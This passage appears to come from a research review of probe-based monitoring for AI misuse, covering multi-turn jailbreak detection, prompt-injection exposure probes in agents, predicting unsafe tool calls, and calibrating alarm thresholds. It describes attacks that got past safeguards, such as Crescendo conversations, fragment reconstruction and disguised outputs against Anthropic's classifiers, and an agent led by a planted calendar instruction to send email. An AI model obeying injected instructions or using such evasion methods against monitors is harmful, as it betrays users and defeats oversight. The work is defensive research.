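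The researchers compared both 537 human-written attacks and 149 successful Crescendo attacks with 2,000 real WildChat chats, sampled to match the lengths of the human-written attacks. The table gives the AUROC for each scoring method.

| Text scored at once | Human-written attacks, Llama | Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user message, highest score kept | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
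| Three user messages, highest score kept | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On the Crescendo attacks, scoring each message separately does no better than chance, as we would expect if each message looks harmless. On the human-written attacks against Llama, it does better than scoring the whole history, even in conversations with seven or more user messages (0.86 compared with 0.74). Many of these attacks probably include one message that is recognizably harmful on its own. The harmful intent in a multi-turn attack is therefore not necessarily spread over several turns, and a detector that ignores context can score well on a benchmark of such attacks.

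On Crescendo, scoring all the messages together made the ranking worse than chance. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the early messages dilute the signal, and that real chats contain emotional or provocative material that looks more dangerous than Crescendo's polite questions. The detector's input also excludes the model's answers, where the harmful content often first appears. Short windows lost their advantage on Qwen, where scoring all the messages together did best, but all the results there were close to chance.

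They also tested a threshold chosen on synthetic harmless chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. With three messages at a time, it flagged 9% of those chats and 91% of the real ones. The harmless conversations in the Gemini test are harder to classify because they concern security, but they are synthetic too, so false alarm rates on real conversations could be quite different.

### Judging an answer within its conversation

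Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read only the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past both classifiers when Anthropic tested them. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a harmful request through a larger harmless text, such as a codebase, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals innocent names. Some of these answers make sense only alongside the prompt, so a classifier that reads only the output can't detect the harm.

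These disguises also make the model less capable. Two attacks combined fragmented requests with disguised answers, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the conversation that produced it. It scores the prompt first, then scores each new batch of tokens as the model writes its answer, using all the preceding text. The first version was a fine-tuned language model, not a probe. The researchers reused their existing prompt classifier without training it specifically on exchanges.

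Paid attackers then tried to break both systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because at the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, with about a one in five chance of two or fewer. The time needed to find the worst attacks also favours the exchange classifier. Attackers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the old system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the new system, after 100 hours. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers don't think this affected the comparison much.

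Scoring the model's answer is especially useful when a harmful request is split across several turns or passages. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond, because it had to put the fragments together. The harm then appears in one place, so the pooling rules designed for buried passages become useful again.

Anthropic's later linear probes also score exchanges as the answer is generated. They may share a weakness found in the Microsoft experiment, where probes trained on single turns rated harmful answers as more benign when the conversation had led up to them gradually. Training on exchanges corrects this only if enough of them have several turns.

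### Harm dispersed through a document

Documents have received less attention than conversations. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences from online comments with harmless ones, numbered them all, and asked three open language models to list the harmful ones. In the main experiments, they varied the length from 600 to 6,000 tokens, the harmful share from 5% to 50%, and the position of the harmful sentences (beginning, middle, end or throughout). They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

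The models found a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences as the input grew longer. They balanced misses and false alarms best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. In tests of position with 1,500-token inputs, Llama 3 did best when the harmful sentences were at the beginning and worst when they were at the end. Llama 3 also recognised explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse, and intent spread over several turns or passages is implied almost by definition.

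The models often estimated the amount of harmful text fairly well but listed the wrong sentences as harmful. A probe only has to decide whether an input is harmful, so it might succeed even when a model can't locate the harmful sentences. But the study tests the models' answers, which can differ from the information in their activations.

Each harmful sentence in this study is harmful on its own. The sentences resemble many small buried passages, so a monitor that scored each one separately could in principle find them. When Llama 3 judged comments one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. The sentences are also random and have no common purpose, so the study can't show whether a model would recognise a plan whose steps are in different chapters.

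No one seems to have published a test of an activation probe on documents where the harm is spread out. Such a test could split a harmful request across several files and compare it with the same fragments rearranged to form something harmless. Only a probe that detected how the fragments fit together could tell the two versions apart. Researchers could score the prompt and the model's answer separately to see whether the probe can detect the harm before the model starts writing.

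## Probes on agents that use tools

A monitor for an agent has to look for more than harmful requests from the user, because an agent with an innocent user can still follow someone else's instructions and forward private files to a stranger.

### One task and the points where a probe can read it

In one of Sinha's test cases from AgentDojo, a user asks an office assistant when their next yoga class is. An attacker has planted an instruction in the calendar to send an email first. The assistant, which runs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, then calls the email tool.

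| Point in the task | What the model has processed | What a probe could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The user has sent the request | System instructions, tool descriptions and the request | A harmful request |
| The calendar entries have arrived | All of that, plus the planted text | Exposure |
| The agent is about to reply | Everything except its own reply | Exposure, and perhaps commitment |
| The agent has written the email call | The unsafe call as well | Commitment, though a simple rule about tools can also catch it |

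Probes for injected instructions usually read a single activation just before the agent starts its reply, so pooling can't dilute the signal. But like suffix probes, they depend on the model's attention to carry the relevant information to that position.

An operator may want to know whether the user asked for harm, whether the agent has read an injected instruction (exposure), and whether the agent is about to act unsafely (commitment). In the yoga task, the user did not ask for harm, but the agent has read an injected instruction and is about to act unsafely.

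Harmful requests, injected instructions and unsafe tool calls need different responses. An operator might refuse the request, warn the agent about the injection, and block the call. If the operator shut down every task in which the agent had merely read an injection, anyone able to email the agent could stop it from working.

### Detecting that the agent has read an injection

Exposure looks like the easiest of these to detect. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues collected AgentDojo runs from eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled each turn positive if the latest tool result contained an attack. Their linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, system instructions and applications all absent from training. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers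 report results from the layer that did best on the test data. Without retraining, the probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks.

The signal was strongest near the start of the agent's reply and weaker after the agent had written its tool call. The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on records of other models' runs, about as well as probes on those models' own activations. An operator who can't access an agent's activations could therefore run its record through a small open model and probe that model's activations, though this requires a second pass over the text. Jiao and Anderson also score trajectories using a separate model's internal states.

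An agent may follow an injected instruction even when a probe detects that it has been exposed to one. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded against the agent. On these successful attacks, the exposure probe still reached 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. The rewriting targeted the agent, so these results don't show that the probe would withstand an attack on itself. In a further test, whenever the probe's score exceeded 0.5, they started the agent's reply with brief reasoning about ignoring injected instructions. This reduced the success rate of difficult attacks against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The agent completed 69.1% of its normal tasks when the probe triggered the reasoning, compared with 54.3% when the reasoning appeared in every turn.

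### How much of the exposure score comes from the injection

A turn that contains an injection also differs from other turns in ways unrelated to the attack. For example, if the planted text always arrives with the first tool result, a probe could label every turn correctly by detecting how many tool results the agent has read.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on six open models, using Dong and colleagues' training method. They first built a classifier from seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It used no activations or words, yet reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications included in its training data. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test.

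They then compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point in the same task. One kind, the clean twin, is the same moment without the injection. Another, the look-alike, keeps the attack's special formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also inserted ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows the median share of harmless cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, again in applications seen in training.

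| Harmless case | Ordinary training | Training with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The ordinary probe detected something about the injection, since it ranked attacks above their matching clean versions with a median AUROC of 0.87. A better-regularised classifier raised this to 0.92 on the same data, and the added training examples raised it to 0.98. At the usual threshold, though, the ordinary probe responded mostly to the situation rather than to the injection.

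Dong and colleagues considered the problem of shortcuts, which Li and colleagues raised for an agent that operates web pages. They answered that the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. We don't think this rules out shortcuts, because a probe that relies on position will do well on both the training and test applications if injections arrive at similar points in both. The control proposed by Li and colleagues addresses this by comparing an attacked step only with the same step of the clean run.

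Training on matched examples makes the probe miss more attacks in applications it has never seen. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags only 58% of attacks written as plain text there, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe. False alarms stay low, with a median of 6% of clean twins flagged. The agent ignored most of the attacks that the probe missed, so the lower detection rate matters less than it might seem.

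Kale and Vishwanath also trained a word-frequency classifier on the text of the latest tool result. With the same matched examples, it separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. Thresholds set on the training applications transferred better for the probe, which flagged a median of 82% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 38% for the text classifier. With thresholds set on normal traffic from the new application, the text classifier flagged more, 87% compared with 74%. So an operator who can collect normal traffic first has less reason to choose the probe for its accuracy.

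### Predicting the unsafe action

Exposure probes don't show whether the agent will obey an injection. Sinha tested that separately, using 240 attacked cases and 40 clean ones from AgentDojo's office application. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the next action in each case, and Sinha counted the action as unsafe if the first tool call named a tool associated with the attacker's goal. Of the attacked cases, 141 were unsafe, and in the other 99 the agent read the injection but stayed safe.

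A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the other 139 can reduce its training error by detecting injections, because all the unsafe cases contain one and the 40 clean cases don't. On Qwen, the probe detected little besides injections. It ranked the 99 attacked but safe cases above the clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Before the action, its AUROC for ranking the unsafe cases above the attacked but safe ones was 0.672.

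The probe's alarms show the same problem. Before the action, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases, all 99 attacked but safe cases, and 18 of the 40 clean ones. Reporting only the 141 correct early warnings would make the probe look like an excellent predictor of unsafe actions.

Sinha then trained probes only on attacked cases, so the probes could not separate the classes by detecting an injection. One probe scores a case by whether its activation is closer to the average activation for unsafe cases or for safe ones. Another is a logistic probe, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss. For comparison, a text classifier used the frequencies of words and word pairs in the visible context. The first column of results below comes from ordinary cross-validation, in which the same user task can appear in both training and test data. For the second column, Sinha never split cases with the same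 user task between training and test data.

| Classifier trained on attacked cases | AUROC | AUROC with cases grouped by task |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-average probe | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Word-frequency text classifier | 0.855 | 0.780 |

Probes can therefore predict the agent's upcoming action usefully, though not perfectly. The logistic probe's 95% interval is 0.799 to 0.897. A threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe actions would also flag about 34 of the 99 cases in which the agent stayed safe.

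The activations also gave no clear advantage over the text. Attacks probably succeed more often with some combinations of user task and injected instruction, and a word-frequency classifier can learn which ones. The attacker's goal alone doesn't explain the result, because when Sinha left each of the six goals out of training in turn, the logistic probe still reached 0.81 to 0.95 on the omitted goal.

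Asking the model to predict whether it would comply with an injection worked much worse. Given the same context, Qwen detected injections almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985, but its predictions of its own compliance reached only 0.615. Developers who test a language-model guard only on attacked and clean cases could therefore wrongly conclude that it predicts actions well because it detects injections well.

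#### What retraining changed

Sinha attributes the poor prediction mainly to the choice of training examples. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.853 when both the training examples and the classifier changed. Retraining the original nearest-average probe on attacked cases raised its AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763. The rest of the gain came with the switch to a logistic probe.

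The comparison is even less favourable on OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the nearest-average probe on attacked cases alone, instead of the mixed data, raised its score only from 0.785 to 0.792, while the logistic probe reached 0.912. The choice of training cases matters for knowing what a probe detects, but a better classifier sometimes improves its accuracy more.

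The mixed training data also produced a different kind of probe on each model:

| Model | Unsafe cases among attacked cases | Mixed training, exposure | Mixed training, coming action | Attacked cases only, coming action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 141 of 240 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 167 of 480 | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 201 of 480 | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

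The last column shows results for logistic probes. With cases grouped by task, the probes scored 0.856 on Mistral and 0.905 on OLMo-2. The text classifier scored 0.806 and 0.905 in the same test.

An exposure score of 0.282 means that the Mistral probe usually ranked clean cases above attacked cases that ended safely. Sinha notes that most of Mistral's negative training examples, 313 of 353, were attacked but safe, so training pushed the probe strongly toward giving such cases low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 had nearly the same mix, with 279 attacked but safe cases and 40 clean ones, and its probe usually ranked the attacked cases above the clean ones. A developer can't infer what a probe has learned from the mix of examples it was trained on and has to test the two rankings separately.

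#### How far ahead, and on which attacks

Each trajectory in the study has only three steps, and the unsafe action comes at the third, so a probe could warn at most two steps ahead. The three steps may be Sinha's monitoring points, which come after the untrusted content, before the choice of tool and before the call runs. If so, a warning two steps early would come within the same decision rather than two tool calls ahead. The results don't show whether a probe could predict an unsafe payment in a longer task, while the agent was still reading documents.

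All three models were tested on AgentDojo, where the successful attacks on Qwen mostly used two phrasings of the injection. Sinha applied the probes trained on the office cases to four other phrasings, with 33 unsafe actions, and to the travel application, with 15. The logistic probe fell to 0.572 on the other phrasings and 0.684 on the travel application. The nearest-average probe scored higher, at 0.756 and 0.837, and the text classifier scored 0.794 and 0.717. With so few unsafe actions, the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the method that did best on the original cases cannot be assumed to do best on others.

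The definition of an unsafe action is also narrow. It covers choosing a tool to serve the attacker, such as sending an email when the user only asked about a yoga class, but not using the right tool with the wrong details, such as paying the correct amount into the attacker's account. A rule that forbids unnecessary tools can stop the first kind of action once the agent has written its call. The second kind is harder to stop with such a rule, so a probe that predicted it would be more valuable.

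### A negative result on the same question

Sinha, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) concluded that probes can't reliably predict unsafe actions. They found a direction in activation space that separated their constructed examples perfectly (AUROC 1.000). They then applied it to 143 contexts just before the agent's turn and 342 cases in which they had supplied the start of the reply. The model went on to act unsafely in all of these, and the direction flagged none of them. Their best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801.

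Sinha suggests that the choice of training examples could explain this failure, but did not rerun Fomin and colleagues' data. We find the explanation plausible but incomplete. Fomin and colleagues' direction missed every unsafe action, while Sinha's first probe flagged every unsafe action and every attack the agent resisted. Both could be detecting how the researchers constructed their examples. But Sinha's remedy, retraining on attacked cases, was for a probe that flagged too much, and it may not help one that misses unsafe actions.

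The two studies may differ more in how they describe the signal than in how strong they found it to be. An AUROC of 0.801 is close to Sinha's 0.795 for cases grouped by task, although the tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. A probe with either score would be far too inaccurate to block actions automatically, but it might still be useful for choosing which cases to check.

### Whether a tool is needed and how risky it is

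Two studies from May 2026 examined how agents decide whether to use tools when no attacker is present. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect whether a task requires a tool. Sinha reports an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 for this probe. The signal was present even when the model failed to act on it. Using the probe's prediction to start the model's reply improved the balance between accuracy and the number of tool calls.

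This result suggests another shortcut for probes that predict unsafe actions. After reading the calendar in the yoga task, a safe agent can answer the user without calling another tool, while an unsafe agent calls the email tool. A probe that detected only whether any tool call was coming would rank the two correctly. A useful control would compare unsafe calls only with cases where the agent was about to make a legitimate call.

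In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays trained separate probes for tool need and tool risk, using GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on function-calling records from NVIDIA. Before each action, their method averages the activations of the last 32 tokens, so a long history can't dilute the result. A network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each average with a small number of active features, which people can inspect to see what contributed to a warning. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that a probe on the raw activations predicts better.

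Their risk labels depend on what kind of tool the task calls for next:

- low risk covers mostly reading and looking things up
- medium risk covers limited creation or changes to data
- high risk covers logging in, sending messages to others, and dangerous commands

Tool need gave a stronger and more stable signal than risk. The risk probe's results depended more on the dataset and on how the risk classes were composed.

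Tool-risk probes and harmfulness probes measure different things. A tool-risk probe should give a high score when an agent sends a birthday greeting for a user, because the message goes to someone else, and a low score when it looks up a stranger's address, even if the user is a stalker. It also can't detect whether the user has authorised an action, which was the whole problem in Jiao and Anderson's invoice example. Its score would still be useful alongside a record of the user's request. In the yoga task, for example, the request only needs a lookup, so a high-risk action would be a good reason to pause.

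### From short harmful prompts to malicious tasks

In the remaining case, the user is the attacker. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, contains malicious requests that take several tool calls to complete. Many models carried out openly malicious tasks without any jailbreak. Developers already have probes trained on short harmful prompts, which would be a natural safeguard here, but we have found no published error rates for such a probe run unchanged on complete malicious trajectories.

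The closest test covers only the start of the task. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the AgentHarm requests both as ordinary chat and with tools available. They computed a harm direction from the chat versions as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then used this direction to rank the tool versions of held-out requests.

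The chat direction reached AUROCs of 0.811 to 0.947 on held-back chat requests and 0.758 to 0.913 on the tool versions. AUROC fell least on Qwen3-32B, by 0.03, and most on Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.14. Llama's refusal rate fell from 94% in chat to 10% with tools, but its activations still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well. A probe could be most useful in cases like this, where the model rarely refuses.

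The test supports transfer from chat format to tool format, but it doesn't test transfer to new subject matter, because both versions contain the same kinds of request from the same benchmark. It also doesn't establish whether a threshold chosen on chat would work with tools. Adding tools shifted the activations along the harm direction, though no more than along random directions, so the threshold could be wrong even if the ranking remained good. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary prompts. Probes trained on a base model ranked prompts about as accurately when applied to later versions of the model, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful.

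Training a model to act as an agent may shift the scores further. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives one example of a harmful task where the probe's score at the last token fell after such training. One example doesn't establish a general pattern, but it is a good reason to recheck a probe after the developer updates the model.

A result for the first decision also gives some information about later steps, because if a probe flags the user's original request and the pooling rule keeps the highest score, the flag remains for the rest of the task. The open problems are harmless tasks whose scores cross the threshold at a later step, and malicious tasks that the attacker has split into harmless-looking steps, so that their purpose becomes clear only from the actions.

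Some evidence from long texts without tools is encouraging. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes on models' reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Max pooling worked best, with an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 72.0% for the last token. Probes trained on existing harmfulness examples placed in templates did almost as well as probes trained on the models' own messages, so training examples don't always have to resemble the monitored text closely. The gap between pooling and the last token also suggests that agent probes that read only one position could miss information when the agent reasons at length before acting.

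*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, used a harmfulness probe as a measuring tool. The researchers trained it on 8,797 examples drawn mainly from chat and jailbreak datasets, counting a harmful question followed by a refusal as harmless. The probe classified 91% of held-back examples correctly. Those examples resembled the training data, so the 91% doesn't measure the probe's accuracy on agent runs.

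### What tool output does to the scores

There is good evidence that tool use changes activations in ways a probe can mistake for harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how each new message or tool result moves the last token's activation. Let h_0 be the activation after the system instructions, h_1 the one after the first new piece of text, and so on. For a direction u associated with harm, their score adds up the movements:

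A_t = (h_1 − h_0) · u + (h_2 − h_1) · u + … + (h_(t+1) − h_t) · u = (h_(t+1) − h_0) · u

The intermediate activations cancel out in the accumulated score, so for a fixed system prompt it equals the output of an ordinary linear probe on the current last token, minus a constant. Taking the highest score over a run then amounts to max-pooling the probe's output over steps.

They tested this on six open models with ASEval, a benchmark that inserts harmful instructions into otherwise harmless tool-using runs. When the direction u was simply the average activation movement in harmful cases minus the average in harmless ones, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.71. Ordinary tool use also moved the activations along u, often enough to hide the small harmful part of the run.

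Wang and colleagues then removed from u the average harmless movement and the main directions in which harmless movements varied. This raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.98. When they examined the removed components on Qwen3-8B, they found that the average harmless movement depended on the position in the run. The next directions separated tool results from user messages, and later ones separated one tool from another. None of them reflected the length of the new text.

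An uncorrected probe's score can therefore change because the agent moves from reading a message to searching a database, even though nothing harmful has happened. The correction mattered less on another benchmark, where every turn advanced an attack and the AUROC was already at least 0.99 without it.

Formatting also affects scores, as Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes showed. Real tool output contains many blocks with headings, warnings and instructions, so similar false alarms could easily occur outside the benchmark.

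These results come from probes that read one token after the tool output. Much less is known about how probes score the tokens inside that output. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* shows high token scores on explicitly harmful phrases such as "hacking tools" and low ones on harmless words. The Gemini tests showed that some probes flag far more long prompts full of code than short ones, but those tests don't separate the effects of code and length. We know of no published comparison of token scores on code, tables and ordinary prose.

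This paragraph is conjecture. A probe trained on short prompts was trained on few column separators, file paths or strings of hexadecimal digits, so it may score them inconsistently. A security scanner's report would also contain many words that look harmful, such as "exploit" and "payload", and commands that stop a program often include the word "kill".

Repetition in tables and logs might affect mean and maximum pooling differently. Suppose the word "attack" gets a high score in each of a server log's 5,000 lines. A mean-pooled probe's score would rise with the share of such tokens. A max-pooled probe's score would depend mostly on the first few lines, since nearly identical text should get similar scores. Its false alarms would therefore increase more slowly with length than the usual calculation for independent tokens predicts. Varied search results could give it many more separate chances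 to produce a high score.

Developers could test these guesses without attack data by presenting the same harmless information as a table, as code and as ordinary sentences, then comparing the token scores.

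## False alarms over tasks with many steps

A monitor that scores an agent after every tool call has many chances to raise a false alarm, as does a probe that uses the highest token score in a long document. If one alarm stops a task, the operator needs to know the share of harmless tasks the monitor would stop, and can't determine this from the probe's accuracy on single steps.

### From steps to whole tasks

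If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and its errors on different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of n steps is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks flagged | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To flag only 5% of ten-step tasks, the probe would have to flag about 0.5% of steps.

Steps in a real task are related, and Gao gives bounds that hold whatever the relation. If p is the false alarm rate at each step and P is the share of harmless tasks flagged, then

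p ≤ P ≤ min(1, np)

If a probe raises 50 false alarms over 100 harmless tasks of ten steps each, it flags 5% of the steps, but the share of tasks it flags depends on how the alarms are distributed. It flags 5% of the tasks if the same five set it off at every step, and 50% if no task sets it off more than once. The step scores can be the same in both cases, and the AUROC per step would then be the same too. Scoring more steps wouldn't show how many tasks are flagged, so the developer has to count alarms by task.

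The chance of a false alarm during an agent task probably lies between the bounds. A step's activations depend on everything before it, so a task about malware analysis may set off a probe on most of its steps. But Wang and colleagues found that a probe's scores on harmless content change when an agent switches tools, so a task that uses a variety of tools has more separate chances of a false alarm.

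### An audit of four kinds of alarm

Gao tested whether probes with good AUROCs also give usable alarms. Gao set each threshold in advance on separate harmless cases, aiming for 95% confidence that at most 5% of new harmless cases would trigger an alarm, or 10% in a second setting. This produced thresholds in three of the four tests. In the table, "combined" means a probe together with a classifier that reads the text.

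| Target and monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Detected at 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Coming refusal, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Injected action, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Injected action, last-token probe | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
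| Injected action, mean-pooled probe | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

The first row uses data from McKenzie and colleagues, where each case is a single input, so false alarms can't accumulate. Detection is still far below what an AUROC of 0.957 might suggest, partly because the threshold was cautious. The 5% threshold was set on only 69 harmless inputs and had to be the highest score among them, so the monitor flagged 0.7% of new harmless inputs instead of the permitted 5%. A larger calibration sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. Adding the probe to the text classifier still raised detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points.

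The last three rows come from AgentDojo. The monitor reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations just after the agent has received an injected instruction, and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Each case pairs one user task with one injection, and the agent attempts it ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt scores above the threshold and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does, so it can count as both.

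The mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This can happen because the threshold was the second-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases. Two harmless cases with unusually high scores were enough to raise the threshold above the scores of all 38 unsafe cases, while two such cases hardly change the AUROC.

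The 10% setting failed in the opposite direction for the other two monitors. The last-token probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, and the combined monitor flagged 15. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more flags would have been about 0.2%. The two sets shared the same benchmark, model and type of attack, but their user tasks differed, which was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold. Operators should expect the same problem when customers bring new kinds of task.

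The activations didn't help on AgentDojo either. At the 10% setting, the text classifier alone flagged the same 22 unsafe cases as the combined monitor and raised the same number of false alarms.

The monitor takes a single reading of each of the ten attempts at a task, so the test shows what happens when a system retries a task but gives little evidence about how false alarms build up over the steps of one attempt. Counting only the first attempt at each case, the combined monitor had 4 false alarms in 34 cases at the 10% setting. That is a lower rate than 15 in 75, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

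The AgentDojo test also had only 38 positive cases, below its minimum of 40, and Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. The mean-pooled probe detected none of the 38, but its true detection rate could still be as high as 9%. None of the audit's four targets is a harmful request as such. The audit is therefore good evidence that a probe can have a high AUROC and still work poorly as an alarm, but it doesn't show how often this happens with harmfulness probes.

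### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

The fourth test, on a web agent, produced no threshold at all, because it had too few independent harmless tasks.

Suppose a developer scores m independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all harmless tasks would exceed it. This can happen only if all m tasks fell outside the highest-scoring share α, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To keep the probability of a bad threshold at or below δ, the developer needs

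(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

and therefore, since log(1 − α) is negative,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% limit on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 tasks. More tasks allow a lower threshold. With 100 tasks, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% limit, or at the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer calibration tasks. If the threshold is the highest score among m harmless calibration tasks, a new harmless task exceeds it with a probability of at most 1/(m + 1), because its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 tasks. This limits the false alarm rate averaged over possible calibration samples, but the rate for the developer's own sample may be higher.

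| Limit on harmless tasks flagged | Tasks needed for 95% confidence | Tasks needed for the average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The web-agent test had 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration. That is enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% on average, but even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, there is a 31% chance that the rate exceeds 5%. Gao required 95% confidence that it would not, so the rule set the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raised an alarm. The audit reports this as an abstention because a 0% false alarm rate is uninformative when the monitor can't flag anything. The probe's AUROC was 0.874.

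Scoring many steps doesn't make up for testing few tasks. The test set in the same experiment had 2,237 scored steps but only 28 harmless templates, because several runs shared a template and each run had many steps. Runs of the same template tend to get similar scores, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence about other tasks than one does.

Even a 5% limit on false alarms is loose for a monitor that looks for rare harm. Suppose one task in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those. If it also flags 5% of harmless tasks, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct, compared with about 44% if it flags 0.1%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) cites earlier research in which repeated false warnings made people trust a monitor less and respond less readily to later alerts.

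A company with millions of users can easily collect 2,995 tasks, but it also has to know that they are harmless. In the example, an unchecked sample of that size would contain about three harmful tasks. If those scored highest, the company would set the threshold at the score of an actual attack, and the monitor would miss most other attacks.

### Setting the threshold on each task's highest score

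A developer can correct for the number of steps by dividing the permitted false alarm rate among them. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. This is called the Bonferroni correction, and it works however the steps are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is never more than the sum of the steps' false alarm rates. But it is stricter than necessary when the same harmless tasks set off the probe repeatedly, and the developer must know the maximum number of steps in advance. It also needs more data. Even the average guarantee requires 399 harmless runs at 0.25% per step, compared with 19 for a single limit of 5% per task.

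*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, presents a simpler method alongside this correction. The developer records the highest score in each harmless run and chooses the threshold from those maxima. A run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the method directly controls the false alarm rate for whole runs, without assuming anything about how steps within a run are related.

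The limit holds only on average across tasks, and long tasks set off false alarms more often than short ones. Suppose half of all tasks have 5 steps, half have 50, and the steps are independent. A threshold that flags 5% of tasks overall would flag about 0.9% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. If users start giving the agent longer tasks, the overall rate rises and the developer has to recalibrate the threshold.

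#### Tests on complete agent runs

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on records from four agent benchmarks. Their monitor reads the agent's actions and tool results rather than activations, and predicts whether the agent will fail its task. They set the threshold on successful runs, with a 10% limit on false alarms. On new successful runs, the average false alarm rates ranged from about 7% to 13%, depending on the benchmark and how far ahead the monitor had to predict.

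On one benchmark, τ²-Bench, the rate exceeded 10% for every version of the monitor. The guarantee allows this because it holds only on average over calibration samples. The versions shared one calibration split and one test split, so an unlucky split would affect them all. The excess is much smaller than in the AgentDojo audit.

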